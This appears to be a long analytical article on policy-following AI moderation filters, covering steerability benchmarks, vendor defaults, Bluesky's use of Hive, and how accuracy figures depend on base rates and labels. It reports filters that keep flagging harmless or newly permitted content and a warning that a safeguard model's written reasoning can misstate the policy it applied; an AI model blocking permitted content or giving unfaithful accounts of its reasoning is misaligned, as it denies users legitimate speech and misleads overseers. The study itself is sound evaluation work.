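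In return for the delay, the forum gets reasoning that can help it find a badly worded rule. If the filter keeps removing complaints about cheaters, staff can read why and rewrite the exception. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. OpenAI also says the reasoning isn't intended for general users, so the forum shouldn't paste it into removal notices.

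Reasoning also makes the threshold less useful. The model has usually settled on one answer before it writes its verdict, so it gives that answer a probability close to 100%. This probably explains DeepSeek's clustered scores in the earlier comparison with Iris. Shieldstral and Iris produce graded scores, so a deployer can adjust more finely how much they flag. With Iris, the deployer can set a high threshold for fraud and a low one for self-harm. The deployer can also instruct Shieldstral to judge strictly or leniently, though the effect of rewording the instruction is harder to predict than the effect of moving the threshold. CoPE normally outputs only a 0 or a 1. Someone running the open weights could calculate a score from the two probabilities, as Shieldstral does, but would have to check that the score separates clear cases from doubtful ones.

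### Steerability

A filter can accept a written policy and still judge content by the habits it learned in training. Steerability is how far its decisions change correctly when the policy changes. To measure it, take one item and two policies that require different answers, and count the pair as correct only if the filter is right under both:

steerability = pairs with both answers correct / all pairs whose correct answers differ

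For the forum, one pair could be the aimbot offer under the full policy and the same offer under a policy without the ban on cheating. A filter that always gives the same answer scores 0%, because it gets exactly one side of every pair right. A filter that picks each answer by coin toss scores 25% on average. Chakrabarti and colleagues use the word more loosely to mean a filter's ability to work under many kinds of policy.

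Most published tests don't count pairs, and their scores can be misleading. SafeEditBench, a test for image filters by Piao and colleagues, uses harmful images and near-copies of them. An image generator made the near-copies by removing the harmful detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the same images under five policies written by an AI model. The policies range from L1, under which every image is safe, to L5, under which even a kiss is a violation. L3 and L4 are the closest to ordinary social norms. Some results are shown below, in percent.

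| Model | L1 (accuracy) | L2 (F1) | L3 (F1) | L4 (F1) | L5 (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on L1 only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |

Llama Guard scored 100 under one policy, L1, and 0 under three others. The 100 is an accuracy score, which Piao and colleagues reported for L1 because F1 is not useful when there are no violations to find. The zeros are F1 scores. A model that always answered "safe" would get 100% accuracy under L1 but zero recall, and therefore zero F1, under the other policies. The model in the second row behaves exactly this way.

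A filter that gave the same answer every time would therefore get four of Llama Guard's five scores. The exception is the 42.4 under L4, which required Llama Guard to flag some violations correctly. So it wasn't completely unresponsive, but its perfect score is no evidence that it followed the permissive policy. Under L5, about 59% of the images are violations, and an F1 of 0 means that it flagged none of them. This is a harsh test of a filter with fixed categories, since Meta never trained it to enforce a ban on kissing.

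GLM-4V-9B, a general-purpose model, made the opposite mistake. Under L1, where every image was safe, it flagged them all and so had an accuracy of 0. Under L5, the strictest policy, its F1 of 73.4% was the best of the eleven models in its comparison, but always answering "unsafe" would have given about 74%. A buyer who looked only at L5 would have chosen a filter that may not have used the policy at all.

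Training a filter on one policy can make it worse at following others. QwenGuard-7B, a specialised version of a Qwen model, averaged 32.8% on SafeEditBench, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.7%. In one example, QwenGuard had learned to treat guns as violations and flagged a revolver in a museum-like display, even though the policy in its prompt allowed historical displays of guns.

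Song and colleagues designed PolicyShiftBench so that a model can't pass by giving an image the same verdict under every policy. The benchmark contains 265 images, each judged under an average of seven or eight combinations of policies. Almost every image is acceptable under some combinations and a violation under others. For instance, a medical policy might allow nudity in an anatomy lesson, while a family policy bans it everywhere. The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, pairs a combination that allows the image with one that it violates, and gives the share of pairs in which the model judges both correctly. This share is calculated for each image and type of risk, then averaged.

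The results show that F1 is a poor measure of steerability. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised filter, and GPT-5.4 had almost the same F1, 59.2% and 57.8%, but their Policy Shift Scores were 3.2% and 45.5%. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%. All six existing specialised filters in the test scored below 11%, far worse than random guessing. Scores this low mean that a filter nearly always either gave the same answer under both policies or changed its answer in the wrong direction.

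The team's own filter, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, scored 72.1%. Its training resembles CoPE's. The team showed the filter the same image under two policies, one that allows the image and one that bans it, and trained it to give the image a higher "unsafe" score under the ban. Without that comparison, average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, even though the model saw the same kind of examples. Written reasoning made this filter slower and worse. It did help general-purpose models without such training. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, improved from 18.6% to 29.8%, but with the 13-second wait.

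The gain from paired examples seems to be real, at least for images and fairly short policies in English. PolicyShiftGuard-7B had an advantage on the benchmark because its own team built it, and some of the team work for Virtue AI, a vendor. But the filter scored 70.4% on the half of the benchmark that used policies held out of training. It also averaged 61.7% on SafeEditBench, compared with 45.6% for a filter from the team that built that test.

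### Tests on text

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tests steerability on text by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy and checking whether the verdict changes to "safe". DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter filter, which was trained specifically for custom policies, passed in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, passed in 64%, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning. On the game forum, a filter that failed this test would keep removing aimbot offers after the forum had decided to allow them.

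The test only checks changes from "unsafe" to "safe", so it can favour a filter that rarely flags anything. That may have helped Qwen3-4B, which had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy. This bias can't explain DynaGuard's result, since a filter that still outputs "unsafe" after the rule is removed must be relying on something other than that rule.

Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict, and DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts about 80% of the time, or 89% with reasoning. A steerable filter has to ignore irrelevant changes as well as respond to relevant ones. Li and colleagues were introducing a competing filter, but a deployer could repeat both checks in an afternoon with a few dozen of its own messages.

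Chakrabarti and colleagues measured CoPE's F1 on policies they had kept out of its training. This is a fair test of new rules within the seven subjects CoPE knows, but a weaker test of how it handles a new subject such as cheating. Calvi and colleagues instead tested Shieldstral by keeping the question the same and changing the text, for example by asking about physical violence and supplying a text about kidnapping. This catches a filter that answers "yes" to everything harmful, but F1, the score they report, can still make such a filter look better than it is. In the set they used during development, about 62% of the correct answers were "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of about 77%. The version of Shieldstral trained only on public data scored 61%, and the final version scored 89%.

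Real policies often contain dozens of rules, and these can depend on each other. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well filters handle this, using 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policies list about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total, and the hardest expresses similar rules in invented terms that the filter has to learn from the policy. To get a case right, a filter has to name every broken rule, usually five to seven, and no others.

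The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this in 38.6% of cases at the simplest level, 2.0% with exceptions and 0.2% with invented terms. The figures for GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models tested, were 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. OpenAI had found a similar weakness in its own test. When the larger gpt-oss-safeguard applied several policies at once, it got every label right for only 46.3% of items.

Most deployers would see higher scores than these, since a forum deciding whether to remove a message doesn't need a perfect list of the rules it broke. Language models wrote the conversations and determined the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the judgments they checked, but not all, so some apparent failures may be labelling errors. Still, the models made familiar mistakes. They often matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether a statement was negated, which is how a filter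 might confuse a complaint about an aimbot with an offer of one. They also applied exceptions because of a single phrase when the rest of the conversation showed that the exceptions didn't fit.

The filters did much better when asked about one rule at a time, with the related exceptions attached. At the level with exceptions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard improved from 2.0% to 42.3% and the smaller one from 2.3% to 28.4%. GPT-5.5 gained less, from 35.3% to 51.5%. Apparently, the smaller filters can apply most individual rules but often fail to apply a long policy as a whole.

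Splitting the policy costs more, though. Suppose the forum has 29 rules and checks each message against each rule in a separate call to the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, with 200 tokens of policy, a 50-token message and 200 tokens of output per call. At the AWS prices given earlier, checking 1,000 messages would cost about $1.67, compared with $0.18 for sending a 2,000-token policy once per message. The forum could avoid most of the extra cost by splitting off only the rules with exceptions, such as the one on cheating, and keeping the simple ones together.

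## Who decides the rules a filter applies

A policy-reading filter seems to leave the decisions to the deployer, because the deployer supplies the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues make this a selling point of CoPE, which they say lets developers enforce their own standards "without relying on predefined value judgments". The argument needs three premises:

1. The deployer writes the rules.
2. The rules settle the cases.
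3. The filter follows the rules.

If all three were completely true, the vendor would have effectively no influence over what a forum allows. In practice, each is only partly true, and someone else decides whatever the deployer leaves undecided.

### The vendor's defaults

A deployer that changes no settings applies the vendor's rules. Microsoft's cloud filter, which runs alongside the AI models that customers rent, sorts text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high). By default, it blocks anything rated medium or high in both users' prompts and the model's answers.

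Microsoft also wrote the definitions of those levels. Its list of default policies puts "Historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification" under medium violence. By that definition, if a tutoring company rents a model for history lessons and keeps the defaults, its chatbot should block a neutral question about the Holocaust. But the same list gives history and education as examples of safe contexts, so whether the chatbot blocks a pupil's question depends on how Microsoft trained the filter.

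The company could raise the threshold so that the filter blocks only high-severity violence, but the filter would then allow instructions for carrying out a violent act as well as the history lesson. Microsoft rates both as medium severity, so no threshold can separate them. Microsoft advertises in *Foundry Safety* that customers can create their own filters, so the company could add one for violent instructions if someone there noticed the gap.

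According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the manual for the older version of its portal, any customer can choose between the three thresholds, but only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn a harm filter off or have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" may apply for this approval, and Microsoft isn't accepting new ones. The manual for the newer portal, as of June 2026, describes much the same restriction. Customers can't edit the default set of controls, but they can create their own set and change its settings for the four harms. They need approval to delete the controls for those harms.

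This affects people with good reasons to handle harmful text. On Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, Andy Bell reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had refused such an application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged". The thread concerned prompts about content moderation, which tend to contain the kind of text that moderators remove. Another developer on the forum, Elhanafy, wanted an AI agent to detect signs of self-harm and then follow the developer's own procedure. Elhanafy reported that, with the filter at its least strict setting, the agent sometimes ignored its instructions or stopped before finishing. One developer's account doesn't establish that the filter caused these problems. Still, Microsoft rates a person's wish to harm themselves as medium severity, so the default blocks messages that a support service most needs to receive.

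Microsoft has reasonable grounds for the restriction, because its computers would produce whatever the filter let through, and some customers who asked to remove a self-harm filter shouldn't be allowed to. But the restriction means that the deployer chooses within a range set by the vendor.

Defaults also pass from one company to the next. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced a ready-made guardrail for harmful content in its release notes, *May 2026* (2026). The guardrail uses Microsoft's filter and its four categories, so a UiPath customer can switch it on without reading Microsoft's definitions. In Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, users can turn off harmful-content protection during a conversation only if their employer's administrator has allowed it.

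Open-weight filters come with default rules too. Meta based Llama Guard's 14 categories on a list of hazards that MLCommons, an industry consortium, drew up for a safety benchmark. A deployer that runs Llama Guard unchanged is using categories that weren't written for its platform.

### Bluesky and Hive

A deployer that does write rules may still leave many definitions to a vendor. Bluesky has nine main labels for harmful posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky uses Hive to automate six of them: pornography, sexual content, sexual art, nudity, graphic media and self-harm. Human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

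The label for sexual art doesn't fit this division very well. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* measured how long after posting each label appeared. Labels for pornography typically took a few seconds, while half of those for sexual art took more than ten days. According to Bluesky's report for 2024, this is because moderators mostly applied the sexual art label when users appealed after the automated system had misclassified their art. Hive's filter therefore mainly determines the other five labels.

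For each image, Hive returns scores for 128 classes, such as blood, underwear and sexual activity. Bluesky's own software, Automod, turns some of these scores into labels. It labels an image as self-harm if Hive's self-harm score is at least 0.96, and as pornography if the sexual activity score is at least 0.90. Bluesky therefore decides which classes matter and how high the scores must be, but Hive decides what counts as sexual activity.

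The audit shows how much depends on Bluesky's settings. The researchers took 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 36 that they considered harmful but that neither Bluesky nor their own run of Automod had flagged. Hive's filter had detected something in all 36, but Bluesky's settings let them through. In 22 of them, a class that Automod uses scored fairly high but below the threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were all in classes that Automod ignores, such as cleavage.

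The researchers treat all 36 as failures, but Bluesky may ignore cleavage on purpose. They also had to use a version of Automod that Bluesky published in 2024 and may have changed since, although it reproduced 311 of 336 existing labels.

Bluesky lets users decide how it filters some kinds of content. By default it hides pornography, puts a warning on intolerant posts and shows nudity with a label, but users can change each setting.

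Majumdar and colleagues tried to give AI models Bluesky's complete policy, but Bluesky publishes label definitions and community guidelines without the detailed rules its moderators use. So they had a language model turn Hive's published explanations of its classes into policy points. Hive has no such explanations for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so for these the researchers added a few phrases from Bluesky's transparency report.

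The result was a "Bluesky policy" of 3,014 words, about 40% of which were these detailed rules. Adding the rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised the models' F1 scores by up to 25%. Anyone who supplies the details therefore has a lot of influence over what a filter removes, even if someone else wrote the principles.

### Lawmakers, app stores and the profession

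National authorities impose some of a deployer's rules. Bluesky runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with their demands, and people who connect from those countries can't switch them off. These services have applied few labels so far. The audit counted 68 from the German service, 31 from the Turkish one, 16 from the Brazilian one and none from the Indian or Russian ones, while the main service applied 18.3 million in 2025. But 25 of the Turkish labels hid whole accounts, which affects much more speech than hiding a post.

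Other laws leave more of the drafting to regulators and companies. Ofcom's *Online Safety Act digital compliance tools glossary* explains that the British act requires Ofcom to issue codes of practice, which recommend measures for meeting the act's duties. Platforms then have to turn those measures into rules that a moderator or filter can apply.

Companies that a platform depends on can also influence its rules. Teaching slides from the Trust and Safety Foundation, the charity linked to TSPA, list Apple's app rules alongside regulation as something that drives the field. Apple requires any app that carries users' posts to have a way to filter objectionable material. A forum that bans pornography to stay in Apple's store is writing a rule that Apple decided on. Payment companies have influence because shops depend on card payments. In July 2025 the games store Steam banned content that might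 break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks.

Professional bodies have a weaker influence, since no one has to follow their standards. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) publishes a schema that lists and defines types of abuse. *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards* (Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared the schema with the community guidelines of 12 livestreaming platforms. They overlapped considerably, especially for Twitch and YouTube, but the schema covered only part of the policies of adult camming sites and of AfreecaTV, a Korean service.

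This doesn't establish that Twitch and YouTube copied the schema, which could just as well have been based on them, because the same people move between platforms, vendors and professional bodies. In interviews cited by Shulruff and colleagues, practitioners described staff taking the habits of the largest companies with them to vendors and start-ups, particularly around the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. TSPA credits Dave Willner, who co-wrote CoPE and works at Zentropi, with co-writing the first version of its chapter on creating and enforcing policy.

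A start-up is probably better off with definitions of harm written by experienced people than with its own first attempt, but those definitions will suit some platforms much better than others. An adult site that starts from a standard list of harms, for example, has to rewrite the parts that classify its whole business as a violation.

The industry is also working towards formal standards. In *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, Tews (2026) argues that organisations have adopted clashing standards and need an international one. Tews presents the Safe Framework, from an industry group, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, as a response. The study by Hallinan and colleagues is a reason to check which platforms any such standard was designed around.

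Research on vendors' ideas of harm has barely begun. At AoIR (2024), a conference of internet researchers, Matamoros-Fernandez presented a project examining how vendors in the European market understand online harms, starting with what they publish on their websites. At the same session, Wright drew on interviews with vendors' founders and employees to argue that moving moderation outside the platform makes it less clear who is responsible for a decision.

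### Rules that don't settle the case

A policy written entirely by the deployer may still be unclear about how to treat many posts. The deployer can look for these gaps with the rewording test that CoPE's developers used on their training policies.

Take a rule that Chakrabarti and colleagues give as an example of vagueness: "prohibit offensive content about protected groups". The test has five steps.

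1. Ask a language model to change the wording as much as it can while keeping the meaning. Suppose it returns "Do not allow insulting material that concerns protected communities."
2. Have an AI tool label the same 500 posts under each wording. Suppose the original flags 60 posts, the new version flags 75, and 45 posts are in both groups.
3. Calculate how well the two sets of flags match. Treating either set as the reference gives the same F1: 2 × 45 / (60 + 75), or about 67%.
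4. Read the 45 posts that only one version flagged, and change the rule to settle them.
5. Repeat until the F1 is above 90%.

The two versions gave the same answer on 455 of 500 posts (91%) because most posts had nothing to do with the rule, so the raw agreement rate would have been misleading.

The 45 disputed posts might include these three:

- "Pensioners shouldn't be allowed to drive." This may be offensive, but it isn't exactly an insult.
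- A user repeats a slur that a stranger shouted at her, to complain about it.
- A crude joke about the Pope. It concerns one man and a church, and perhaps also Catholics in general.

Whoever wrote the rule never answered these questions. A revised version might ban posts that insult people, or demand worse treatment for them, because of their age, disability, ethnicity, religion, sex or sexual orientation. It might allow posts that quote an insult to criticise it, and posts that mock a belief, an institution or its leader. If the new rule flags 50 posts and a rewording of it flags 52, with 48 in common, the F1 is 2 × 48 / (50 + 52), or 94%, and the rule passes.

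For CoPE, the team reworded the policies with Claude 3 Opus and applied them with SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4. The method is cheap enough for a small forum because people read only the disputed posts.

A rule can pass the test and still be unclear. Neither of the first two wordings lists the protected groups, so the tool might assume the same list both times, perhaps one from American law. The labels would then match perfectly on posts about groups that the deployer never considered, and the test wouldn't show that the model had chosen which groups to protect. Having a second tool or a few people apply the rule would expose some of these assumptions.

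The test can also raise false alarms. Some of the disagreement may come from a bad paraphrase, since "insulting" is narrower than "offensive", and some may be random. Running the same wording twice would show how much is random.

A deployer should also be careful about dropping rules that keep failing, because its policy would then depend on what its tools can handle. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that very subjective categories may never reach 90%, but suggest that the requirement is still useful because it forces people to spell out their criteria. That's often true, but harassment, for example, can depend on what has happened between two people before. CoPE's lowest F1 was 73%, on harassment, and its makers couldn't tell whether the data was inconsistent or the subject was hard.

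### Longer policies

Another way to settle more cases is to write more. Majumdar and colleagues counted the words in four platforms' policies:

| Part of the policy | Bluesky | X | TikTok | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions of labels | 242 | 423 | 2,810 | 1,854 |
| Principles and reasons | 1,574 | 2,668 | 1,993 | 3,156 |
| Detailed rules | 1,198 | 6,321 | 5,840 | 21,288 |
| Total | 3,014 | 9,412 | 10,643 | 26,298 |

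Meta has about twice as many words of principles as Bluesky but 18 times as many words of detailed rules. The difference in what the companies themselves have published is even larger, because most of Bluesky's detailed rules in this count came from Hive's documentation.

Large platforms write so many rules partly because they don't want thousands of moderators using their own judgement. Chakrabarti and colleagues, two of whom work at Zentropi, say that frontline reviewers are largely forbidden to use discretion, so policy teams keep adding rules for new kinds of difficult cases.

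However, longer policies are harder for filters to follow. In the SafePyramid test described earlier, results fell sharply once the policies had exceptions and conditions. So a deployer that adds exceptions to settle more cases may get a filter that applies fewer of them correctly. A longer policy would also cost more to use. Meta's policy would be roughly 35,000 tokens, and at the AWS prices used earlier, sending all of it with every message would cost about $2.50 per 1,000 messages, compared with $0.18 for a 2,000-token policy.

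A detailed policy doesn't remove disagreement either. Majumdar and colleagues gave the full Bluesky policy to two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and usually got the same label from both. One exception was a crude insult aimed at Christ, which Gemma labelled intolerant, as an attack on Christians, and Qwen labelled rude because of the language. Rules in the policy could support either label.

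Two of the researchers then independently judged which model's decision was better in such disagreements. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it acceptable, the two researchers had the same preference only 40% of the time (they could also answer "both" or "neither"). For posts like these, a deployer decides the outcome by picking a model, though it probably thinks of that as a technical choice.

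### What the filter brings from training

A filter may not follow even a clear rule. The steerability tests described earlier often found this, mainly in filters trained on a fixed list of harms. Majumdar and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on real posts. They took 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, none of which they judged harmful. Llama Guard flagged 15.3% of them under its own taxonomy and 4.5% when the prompt contained Bluesky's policy instead. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model from which Meta built Llama Guard, flagged 2.0% under Bluesky's policy.

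The policy text changed Llama Guard's behaviour a great deal, but Meta's training still seems to have had some effect. Shieldstral, which Mistral built to take custom rules, flagged 7.3% under Bluesky's policy. If a filter blocks a news outlet's harmless post, it makes little difference to the outlet that the platform's written policy would have allowed it.

The researchers also asked Gemma and Qwen to cite the parts of the policy that supported each decision on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules never appeared in either model's citations. This is limited evidence that the models ignored those rules, because some rules cover subjects such as spam and copyright, which would rarely come up in posts labelled for other harms, and a model's citations may not reflect how it reached its answer. A deployer could still run the same check on its own content and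 look into any rule that should have come up but didn't.

### The case for written policies

Vendors can accept all of this and still argue that a written policy beats the alternative. In a fixed-policy filter the working rules are spread across thousands of labelled examples that the deployer never sees. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that even vendors with public taxonomies often keep the data behind their severity scores private, although this data determines how a category works in practice. They also cite research in which moderation filters gave different verdicts because of details as arbitrary as the random seed used in training. No one decided those cases at all. (CoPE is a fine-tuned model too, so this could also happen to its verdicts.)

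The argument is convincing when it comes to changing rules, since editing a sentence is much quicker than retraining a filter.

For inspecting a filter's rules, whether the policy is public matters more than whether it is written down, because only people who have the text can read it. A forum's users can't see the policy it sends to a filter unless the forum publishes it. Outsiders can't see the rules for Bluesky's moderators, while Hive, which sells a fixed-policy filter, publishes explanations of its classes.

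Vendors also increasingly help write the rules. Shulruff and colleagues describe software that policy teams use to set and refine their rules, including through drag-and-drop decision trees. A deployer that fills in a vendor's template is writing its own rules only in a limited sense.

Publishing the policy would help with much of this, particularly if it came with a record of changes and some correctly labeled example posts. Bluesky already publishes its labels as it applies them, and it released the code that turns Hive's scores into labels. This let outsiders work out that 22 harmful posts had fallen below a threshold and 14 had scored highly only in classes that Bluesky ignores.

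## What vendors' accuracy figures mean

A filter's accuracy score depends on the policy it was given, who made the reference labels, the threshold, and the base rate of violations. Whether it is the "most accurate" also depends on which rivals it was compared with.

The same model can score very differently from one test to another. Three vendors have compared their own filters with the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard: Mistral in *Shieldstral*, Reflection in the Iris paper by Ovalle and colleagues, and Zentropi in *CoPE-B-A4B*, a page published in May 2026 with the second version of its filter. Their results for the OpenAI model appear below with OpenAI's own.

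| Source of the score | What gpt-oss-safeguard judged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Shieldstral* | Machine-written texts about narrow categories of harm | 94.1% |
| *Shieldstral* | Public text benchmarks, on average | 84.9% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, under OpenAI's policies | 82.9% |
| OpenAI | ToxicChat, a set of messages from users to a chatbot | 79.9% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Requests to AI systems | 76.5% |
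| Zentropi | Texts on seven subjects, under policies new to Zentropi's filters | 75% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, under Reflection's policy | 72.0% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Responses from AI systems | 67.9% |

Some of this spread may come from settings, since Mistral and Reflection ran the model at high reasoning effort and Zentropi ran it at the default. But a 26-point gap for one model means a buyer can't compare one vendor's 91% with another's 84% unless both come from the same test.

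### When violations are rare

Suppose a filter has 93% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, about what Iris achieved on AI responses in its maker's test. A vendor tries it on 1,000 items, half of them violations. The filter catches 465 of the 500 violations and wrongly flags 25 of the 500 acceptable items. Its precision is 465 / 490, or about 95%, and its F1 is about 94%.

A platform then runs the filter on a million posts. When Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts, they judged 2.7% to be violations. At that base rate:

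- The million posts contain 27,000 violations, and the filter catches 93% of them, or 25,110.
- The other 973,000 posts are acceptable, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of them, or 48,650.
- Precision is 25,110 / (25,110 + 48,650), or about 34%.
- F1 is 2 × 25,110 / (73,760 + 27,000), or about 50%.

The filter is no worse than before. It still misses 7% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts, but there are now 36 acceptable posts for every violation. For any recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

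precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The filter would need a false-positive rate below 0.3% to reach 90% precision on this platform with the same recall. These figures are uncertain because the 2.7% base rate comes from only 27 of 1,000 posts. Precision would be 28% if the true rate were 2%, and 44% if it were 4%. Conversations with an AI system will have a different base rate.

Whether 34% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged posts. The tool is useful if people review them, because reviewers can find 93% of the violations by checking 73,760 posts instead of a million. But if the platform removes flagged posts automatically, it wrongly deletes 48,650 of them.

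Vendors have a good reason to test on sets with many violations. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 27 violations to measure recall on, and vendors would have to pay people to label the other 973 posts. The practice is harmless if the vendor also publishes recall and the false-positive rate, because a buyer can put those into the formula with its own base rate, which it can't do with F1 alone.

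The effect shows up in published results. Ovalle and colleagues tested filters on part of OpenAI's 2022 dataset, in which 26% of the items were harmful, and then on a version in which they repeated harmful items until these made up half the total. Shieldstral's F1 rose from 73.3% to 88.6% with no change to the filter and no new examples.

Majumdar and colleagues found a similar gap on real posts. Four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, each had an F1 of 92% on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which were violations. On random posts, their F1 scores ranged from 41% to 60%. GPT-5.6's precision fell from 87% to 31%, which the lower base rate of violations could explain. The base rate can't explain the fall in recall, from at least 96% for each model to between 58% and 67%. Recall probably fell because the violations Bluesky had already found were easier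 to detect. A vendor that tests on content an earlier filter caught will probably overstate recall too.

### Whose policy?

OpenAI's 2022 dataset appears twice in the first table. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% when OpenAI gave it OpenAI's policies and 72.0% when Reflection gave it the policy behind Iris. The larger version fell from 82.9% to 61.9%. Prompts and settings may account for part of these drops, but a filter that correctly follows Reflection's rules cannot match every label made under OpenAI's.

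Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore argue that a test should give the filter both the policy and the content, because the correct label depends on both. They point out that most public benchmarks don't disclose the guidelines their labellers followed. The argument is strong, because it is unfair to score a filter against a rule it wasn't given.

Reflection's answer was to remove the items that conflicted with its policy. It asked two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, to judge every item in ten public benchmark sets, and dropped an item if both disagreed with its original label. This removed about 16% of the items. Nearly nine in ten of those had been labelled harmful, and one set, HarmBench's requests, lost 42% of its items. The average F1 scores before and after were:

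| Filter | Requests, all items | Requests, after removal | Responses, all items | Responses, after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 81.6% | 94.1% | 82.0% | 93.3% |
| Shieldstral | 81.9% | 87.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller) | 72.2% | 88.6% | 74.0% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.0% | 94.0% | 77.8% | 93.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.9% | 94.2% | 78.1% | 93.1% |

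Reflection correctly describes Iris as the strongest specialised filter on the reduced sets, but on the full sets Shieldstral was slightly ahead on requests and clearly ahead on responses. Mistral had trained Shieldstral on a large collection of publicly available safety datasets, so it had probably learned how such datasets tend to be labelled.

Removing the questions raised the scores of DeepSeek and GLM by 15 to 17 points and those of Reflection's filter, Iris, by only 11 to 13, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Reflection deleted the questions Iris got wrong. Iris had been about four points ahead of the other two and ended up roughly level with them. DeepSeek and GLM may have benefited from helping to choose the questions, but Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that played no part in the choice, gained about as much. Reflection also published the full results, so readers can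 see the effect of the removal.

Scores on the full sets measure agreement with other people's labels, while scores on the reduced sets measure agreement with Reflection's policy, at least as DeepSeek and GLM apply it. Both have limited relevance to a deployer with its own rules.

Excluding a filter from tests of harms it wasn't designed to catch can also hide gaps that matter to a buyer. Chakrabarti and colleagues left Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma out of some comparisons because the harm being tested was outside their taxonomies. That's fair to the filters and reasonable in a research paper, but a game forum that buys a filter with no category for cheating will miss the aimbot offers, and its own test should count them as misses.

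### Who made the reference labels?

Mistral's headline figure for adaptability, an F1 of 91.3%, comes from a test set that Mistral generated. According to *Shieldstral*, one language model wrote the texts, and a second checked the labels and discarded items that failed. Shieldstral's training data included millions of examples made in much the same way.

The team took precautions against testing only what the filter had memorised. It designed a separate taxonomy of 52 narrow categories, none of which exactly matches a training category, and used different language models and starting texts. A rival, gpt-oss-safeguard, won the test with 94.1%, so any bias towards Shieldstral was too small to put it first.

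Machine-written examples are likely to be tidier than real messages, and discarding those on which two models disagree removes many hard cases. Both effects raise every model's score. On Reflection's benchmark, Shieldstral's F1 was 73.5% on requests and 71.0% on responses.

Mistral announced that Shieldstral "matches or outperforms" open guard models up to seven times its size on tests that include policy adaptability. On that test, a rival nearly seven times its size scored 2.8 points higher. Someone could call that a match, but a buyer who read only the announcement wouldn't know that the larger model did better.

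CoPE's labels have a different weakness. Its makers drafted them with SafetyKit, another vendor's moderation tool, and people reviewed only the texts that got different labels under two wordings of a policy. If SafetyKit gave a text the same wrong label under both wordings, nobody would have reviewed it. CoPE was trained and tested on labels made this way, so it could be scored as correct for repeating SafetyKit's mistakes, while a rival that applied the policy correctly would be scored as wrong.

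Chakrabarti and colleagues needed thousands of labels under many conflicting policies, which would have been very expensive to produce by hand. They kept the test policies and texts out of training, and also used an outside dataset, Ethos, for hate speech:

| Filter | Hate speech, CoPE's own test set (F1) | Hate speech, Ethos (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoPE | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 84% |
| ShieldGemma | 80% | 82% |
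| Llama Guard 3 | 74% | 83% |

CoPE led by 4 to 17 points on its makers' labels but by only 0 to 2 points on those of Ethos, an outside dataset. The larger lead depends on the makers' own labels, but this doesn't prove that those labels were biased. Ethos may use a more conventional definition of hate speech, which would suit the fixed-policy filters. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that no outside datasets with published guidelines exist for most other subjects, so a similar check wasn't available. They also acknowledge in-kind support from SafetyKit and OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o.

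Zentropi has since retested the first CoPE model on a dataset with revised labels. Its F1 on hate speech was 81%, and its precision was 71%, down from 89%. The texts and policies may also have changed, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. A buyer relying on the earlier 91% figure would have expected far fewer false alarms.

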